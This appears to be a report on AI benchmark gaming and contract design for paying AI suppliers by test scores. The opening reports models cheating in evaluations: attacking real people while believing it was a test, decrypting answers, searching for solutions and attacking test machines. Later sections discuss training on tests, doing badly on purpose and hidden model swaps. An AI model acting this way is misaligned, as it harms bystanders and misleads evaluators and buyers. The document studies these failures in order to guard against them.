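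Models sometimes mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people, so mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks.

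These experiments concern safe behaviour, but recognising a test can also inflate a model's score for ability, which is the kind of score most buyers pay for. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computers that ran the test. More capable models did not cheat more often. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand and, as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated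 the scores they publish. A vendor that reports its own scores has less reason to be so thorough. In the model above, this kind of cheating adds to g without any decision by the developer, so a promise not to train on the test would not prevent it.

The closest thing to a fuel recorder for AI is a record of real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes running a new model on past conversations with identifying details removed. Real conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence, since users' conversations are private. The EU collects fuel data from many carmakers, but a buyer of an AI system would usually have to rely on the developer's own account or collect records from its own staff.

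### Governments also have a reason to move the index

Parties to a contract can move a reference value without any machine learning, as they did with Argentina's inflation figures and LIBOR, and the model applies to these cases too. A government with hundreds of billions in indexed debt has a far larger w than any AI vendor, so if g is close to zero in most countries, k must be very large. Independent statisticians, published methods and the risk of a scandal all deter manipulation. Argentina weakened these deterrents when it took control of its statistics office. The difference between a price index and a test score is therefore one of degree, and depends on institutions as much as on what the number measures.

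Very few people can alter a national price index, while anyone who trains a model can prepare it for a test. Outsiders can also check a price index more easily than an AI score. Cavallo could measure Argentine inflation from supermarket websites because a price is the same whoever records it. Someone who doubts an AI score can write new questions, but must then show that they test the same ability and are equally hard.

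### Preparation that also teaches

Training for a test can make a model better at the work the test represents. Suppose that each gamed point also brings a fraction λ of a point of real improvement. The overpayment becomes

(1 − λ)w²/k.

With λ at one half, the payroll firm's overpayment falls from £100,000 to £50,000 and the real share rises from 80% to 90%. With λ at one, the preparation is another way of improving the system. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes attempts to distinguish cases where pursuing a substitute measure helps the real goal from cases where it does harm, and treats causation as a central question. Practising repairs on varied software probably makes a model better at repairs in general, while memorising the answers to 500 known tasks probably doesn't.

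The experiments with Arena data and SWE-bench training suggest that λ can be low for narrow training, but both used fairly small models. λ may be much higher for a leading developer, which trains on a far wider range of material. It may also be higher when the test directly measures the behaviour the payer wants, such as the refusals in the Chinese question banks.

### How far a held-out test helps

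Keeping questions secret raises k. If the cost of gaming rises fourfold, from £25,000 to £100,000, the payroll firm's overpayment falls from £100,000 to £25,000 and the real share rises to 94%. But the overpayment grows with the square of w, the payment per point, so doubling w would bring it back to £100,000.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to score such protections. They examined 26 AI benchmarks and identified 57 ways in which a test could mislead someone who relied on it. One was that developers could run the test as often as they liked, which they rated 0.8 on a scale from zero to one. Restricting those runs cut the risk to

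0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24.

These numbers are expert judgments, not measurements, and when five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately. All 26 benchmarks still had significant risks in at least one respect. McGregor and colleagues also accept that secrecy has a drawback, because researchers make faster progress with tests they can download.

The protection wears off, too. Esposito and Zhang model a question's power to separate leading models as

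closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure).

A question's exposure is zero if nobody could have prepared for it and one if developers or models can fully predict it. A half-exposed question has half its original power, and a question that has become too easy has little power even if it remains secret. In the model, halving the combined power of all the questions doubles the noise in the score. By contrast, prices in the CPI remain just as informative when shoppers know which goods it includes.

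An administrator can write new questions, but Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise ever faster as models improve, because few experts can still write questions that are hard enough. They also expect a private administrator to spend too little on new questions, because it pays the full cost of a better test while most of the benefit goes to buyers, regulators and others who use the score for free.

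## Contract and regulatory terms that reduce basis risk and gaming

Suppose a tax agency hires a supplier whose AI model drafts replies to taxpayers' letters. A hasty contract might read:

*The agency will pay £1 million a year if the model scores at least 80% on the Casework Test.*

Suppose a government agency agrees to pay an AI supplier £1 million if its model scores at least 80% on the Casework Test, an imaginary benchmark with 400 questions. The supplier could train on the questions, report the best of ten attempts, or submit a more expensive model than the one that answers the agency's letters. It would also receive nothing for a score of 79.75%, which is one question short. Better terms can reduce these problems, but most of them cost money or give one side a reason to object.

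### A threshold or a sliding payment

When a model's true rate of correct answers is 80%, a score from 400 questions has a standard error of two points, so luck often decides whether the supplier passes. The parties could agree a sliding payment instead:

*The agency will pay £50,000 for each point above 70%, up to £1 million at 90%.*

| True rate of correct answers | Average payment with the threshold | Average payment with the sliding scale |
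|---|---|---|
| 76% | £30,000 | £300,000 |
| 79% | £340,000 | £450,000 |
| 80% | £530,000 | £500,000 |
| 81% | £720,000 | £550,000 |
| 84% | £990,000 | £700,000 |

For a supplier at 80%, luck gives the payment a standard deviation of about £500,000 under the threshold and £100,000 under the sliding scale. The threshold also makes gaming more attractive to a supplier near it, because going from 80% to 81% is worth about £190,000 under the threshold and £50,000 under the sliding scale.

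The agency's finance department might object to paying £300,000 for a model that scores 76% if staff have to rewrite most of its letters. The payment scale could instead start at the lowest useful score. If that is 78%, the payment has to rise by about £83,000 a point to reach £1 million at 90%, and this steeper rise restores some of the incentive to game the score.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, studied a supplier that can secretly use a cheaper model. They proved that if a higher score is always stronger evidence of the better model, a threshold minimises the most the buyer might have to pay. But they assumed that the supplier is indifferent to risk and can raise its score only by running a better model, while the tax agency's supplier can also train for the test.

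A regulator must either grant or refuse a licence, but it can order a longer test first when the result is close to the pass mark. Applicants would pay for the extra testing and wait longer for a decision.

### Which score counts

The agency can borrow several terms from bonds and reference rates, starting with a precise description of the number:

*The score is the result on version 3 of the test. The administrator will run it between 1 and 14 March on the system then answering the agency's letters, with the same tools and settings and one attempt per question.*

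When US agencies write a private standard into a regulation, federal rules in the eCFR require them to state its title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. A contract tied to an AI score should identify the test in the same way. It should also specify the test set-up, since GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differed by about 37 points. The settings should match those used in the service, though the supplier may object that slower, more expensive ones would show its model at its best. Otherwise, the agency would be paying for a quality its taxpayers never get.

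The contract also needs an administrator without a stake in the result:

*The administrator will receive a fixed fee, half from each party, and no other money from either.*

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how OpenAI funded the creation of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and how the partners kept the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the test was only verbal. Esposito and Zhang argue that the more depends on a test's scores, the more companies gain from influencing its design. The agency also has a stake, because a low score saves it money. A neutral tester may be hard to find, since many testing companies also sell services to AI developers. The parties could adopt the IOSCO principles on conflicts of interest, which were written for financial reference rates.

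The next term deals with revisions and mistakes:

*The first published score determines the payment. If either party shows within 90 days that a marking error moved the score by more than half a point, the parties will settle the difference.*

The first sentence follows the practice for TIPS, which *Appendix C to Part 359* of the Code of Federal Regulations also applies to US savings bonds. The second sentence departs from that practice because the agency and its supplier, unlike bond investors, can easily repay each other. Both must wait 90 days before the amount is certain, and the half-point minimum keeps them from arguing over every question.

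Finally, the parties need a fallback:

*If the administrator publishes no score by 30 April, the previous score applies, provided that the supplier has not changed the model. Otherwise the agency will pay at a rate of £500,000 a year until a score is available. It will pay nothing while the supplier is causing the delay.*

The U.S. Treasury replaced the missing October 2025 CPI by extending a trend, but doing the same with a model's scores would reward the supplier for progress it might not have made. A supplier with a much better new model will dislike the £500,000 rate, but both sides can plan for it. Any insurance or subcontracts the supplier has that depend on the same score should use the same fallback. Otherwise, the supplier will face a mismatch like the one that arose between US bonds and swaps.

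### Pinning a version or following the latest

A contract that names a specific version of an evaluation can become outdated, because the questions may leak or become too easy. If the contract follows the latest version instead, the evaluation's administrator gains power over the price, as holders of UK index-linked gilts discovered with their own index when the authorities decided to reform the RPI.

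Suppose the contract keeps version 3, and preparation for that version adds two points a year to the score without improving the letters. The agency then overpays by £100,000 in the first year, £200,000 in the second and £300,000 in the third. If the contract instead follows the latest version, the supplier can lose just as much. Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points between two versions of the Artificial Analysis index in a month, and a fall of that size would cost this supplier £600,000 a year even though its model had not changed.

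Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a US rule that adopts a publication covers only the approved edition, not future revisions. But according to an older notice in the Federal Register, many regulations still cited editions that their publishers had since revised, and some agencies were enforcing the later editions anyway, so anyone who relied on the published rule could have followed the wrong standard.

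The agency can pin the version for a year at a time and link the versions when it changes:

*Before adopting a new version, the administrator will test the deployed system on both versions in the same week and move the payment scale by the difference.*

If the system scores 82% on version 3 and 71% on version 4, the payment scale moves down by 11 points, so that it starts at 59% and reaches £1 million at 79%. This keeps the supplier's payment the same on the day of the change. No single linking factor works for every model, but this contract only needs one that works for the model it covers.

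The method has two weaknesses. If four of the 82 points came from training on the old questions, the agency will keep paying £200,000 a year for them. The supplier also gains from doing badly on version 4 in the week of the change, because a lower starting point makes later progress look larger. Testing without notice makes it harder to do badly on purpose. A supplier that expects the new test to suit its rivals may still object, so the terms could let either party keep the old version for one more year and then leave the contract.

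### Choosing a test and limiting what depends on it

The Casework Test is imaginary, but a real agency could use BenchRisk, the rating system from McGregor and colleagues, to compare existing tests. BenchRisk lists 57 ways a test can mislead its users and 196 remedies, and it rates each test from 0 to 100 in five areas. One area is longevity, which is how well a test is protected against losing its value over time. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scored 52 for longevity, while the public version scored 9. Only AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, scored higher, at 75. The other tests scored 28 or less.

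These ratings are a useful warning about public tests but weak grounds for choosing between two similar ones. AILuminate and BenchRisk share at least one author, and test owners who rate their own work don't have to provide evidence. A comparison of seven tests was too small to show whether a high longevity rating predicts a longer useful life. The agency would probably learn more from the list of failures than from the totals.

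For its own test, the agency could require fresh questions:

*The administrator will write 400 new questions each year and keep them secret until the test. The supplier may not store them or use them for training.*

The second sentence is necessary because the supplier's system receives every question during the test. Shumaker warns that vendors often take a broad view of their right to use customers' data to improve their service. New questions are also expensive. In the gaming model, with a payment of £50,000 a point, secrecy cut the overpayment from £100,000 to £25,000. At £200 a question, 400 new ones would cost £80,000, slightly more than the £75,000 saved, so several agencies would have to share the cost to make it worthwhile.

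A related term concerns training data:

*The supplier will disclose any data it bought or made for training that resembles the test.*

The agency would then learn about purchases like the one that caused the dispute over Motif in South Korea. Developers will object that their training data are a trade secret, and a supplier that rents another company's model may not know what data it was trained on.

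The administrator can look for gaming by testing the model on old and new questions. Suppose it scores 88% on last year's 400 questions and 80% on this year's 400. The eight-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions may simply be harder, which the administrator can check by testing other models on both sets. Even if difficulty doesn't explain the gap, the old questions may have entered the training data by accident.

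If the agency can prove deliberate gaming, repayment alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose gaming brings in £100,000 and the agency proves it one time in four. A supplier that only has to return the money still gains £75,000 on average. It would have to pay £400,000 when caught to make gaming unprofitable:

*If the supplier deliberately trained on the test questions, it will repay four times what it gained.*

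If a contract sets a penalty far above the loss, suppliers will fear that a false accusation could ruin them, and some courts may refuse to enforce the penalty. A ban from future contracts may deter a large supplier more than the penalty would.

The agency can also limit how much money depends on one score. If it splits the £50,000 a point equally between two tests, each point on one test is worth £25,000. In the gaming model, where the overpayment is w²/k, this cuts it from £100,000 to

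2 × £25,000²/£25,000 = £50,000.

Real improvement raises both scores and still earns £50,000 a point, so the supplier has as much reason to improve the model as before. This works only if the supplier has to prepare for each test separately. Two tests made from similar questions would save little. Every extra test also costs money to run.

### Checking the system that answers the letters

A supplier could pass the annual test and then quietly use a cheaper model for the letters. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) describes drops in quality as well documented, but *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) notes that nobody has officially acknowledged misreporting a model for profit.

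One remedy is to pay for each letter that passes an automatic quality check. Suppose the good model costs the supplier 30p a letter and passes 90% of the time, while a cheap one costs 10p and passes 80% of the time. If the agency pays w for each pass, the supplier prefers the good model when

0.90w − £0.30 ≥ 0.80w − £0.10,

so w must be at least £2. If the agency doesn't know the supplier's costs but is sure that they differ by at most 25p, it has to pay £2.50. If the cheap model passes 85% of the time, the original 20p difference requires £4.

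Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 study, using three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama model on two programming tests. Not knowing the supplier's exact costs raised the necessary payment by about 15%. The easier test required higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. On a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, the contract that minimised the largest payment paid nothing for poor answers, a standard rate for most and extra for the best. Uncertainty about costs raised that largest payment from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens, an increase of 7.6%, although the study reports 1.7%.

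At £2 a pass, the agency pays an average of £1.80 for a letter that costs 30p to produce. It could instead pay 50p for each pass and charge £1.50 for each failure. The supplier would still get £2 more for a pass than for a failure, but the average payment would fall to 30p, just enough to cover its costs. Saig and colleagues rule out such charges. In practice the supplier could put down a deposit to cover them, but a small company might not be able to afford one.

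Automatic checks make mistakes, so the agency may want a person to look again at some letters. Garbuz and colleagues give an example in which doing the work properly costs the supplier £1 more, to put their numbers in pounds, and a second inspection costs the buyer £1. Good work passes both checks 36% of the time, and the most successful shortcut passes both 30% of the time. The payment for passing both must therefore be at least £1/(0.36 − 0.30) = £16.67. The buyer inspects only the 60% of cases that pass the first check, so its average cost is

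0.36 × £16.67 + 0.60 × £1 = £6.60.

Inspecting at random is cheaper, but the contract must limit how inspection can change the payment. If the buyer inspected only one in a thousand of those cases and multiplied the payment by a thousand, the supplier's average income would stay the same and inspection would cost almost nothing. But the supplier would receive £16,667 about once in 2,800 jobs and nothing otherwise, which no real company would accept. Garbuz and colleagues therefore consider a rule that inspection can only lower the payment. Under the best plan that follows this rule, the buyer inspects 62.5% of the cases that pass the first check, which costs £6.375.

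*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this research, used answer length as the free first check. Under its contract, the buyer inspected answers of up to 250 characters and paid $0.47 if people preferred them to a reference answer. Longer answers earned $0.03 without inspection. The buyer's gain was 14% higher than under the best contract that did not choose inspections this way. But the calculation treats answer length as a fixed feature of each model, and a supplier could easily tell a cheap model to write shorter answers.

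The agency's right to leave creates another problem. If it pays for each success but stops after the first, the supplier receives one payment however long the work takes. When Velasevic and colleagues compared two models on software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much. Reaching a first success with Opus would cost about 2.75 times as much on average, so the supplier would use Sonnet. Paying only for a perfect record also fails if the agency leaves after the first failure, because the supplier then never gets paid.

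They propose an audit that remains fair whenever the buyer stops. For a supplier that promises 90% acceptable letters, the audit could start at E = 1 and multiply E after each reviewed letter by

1 + 2 × (0.9 − s),

where s is 1 for an acceptable letter and 0 for an unacceptable one. A good letter multiplies E by 0.8 and a bad one by 2.8. If the supplier keeps its promise, E stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 80 is at most 1/80. The contract could say:

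*The administrator will review letters at random and restart the audit each quarter. If E reaches 80, the agency may withhold that quarter's payment.*

An honest supplier then has at most a 5% chance of losing a payment in a year. The audit needs roughly 50 letters to reach 80 if only 75% of letters are acceptable, and about 160 if 80% are.
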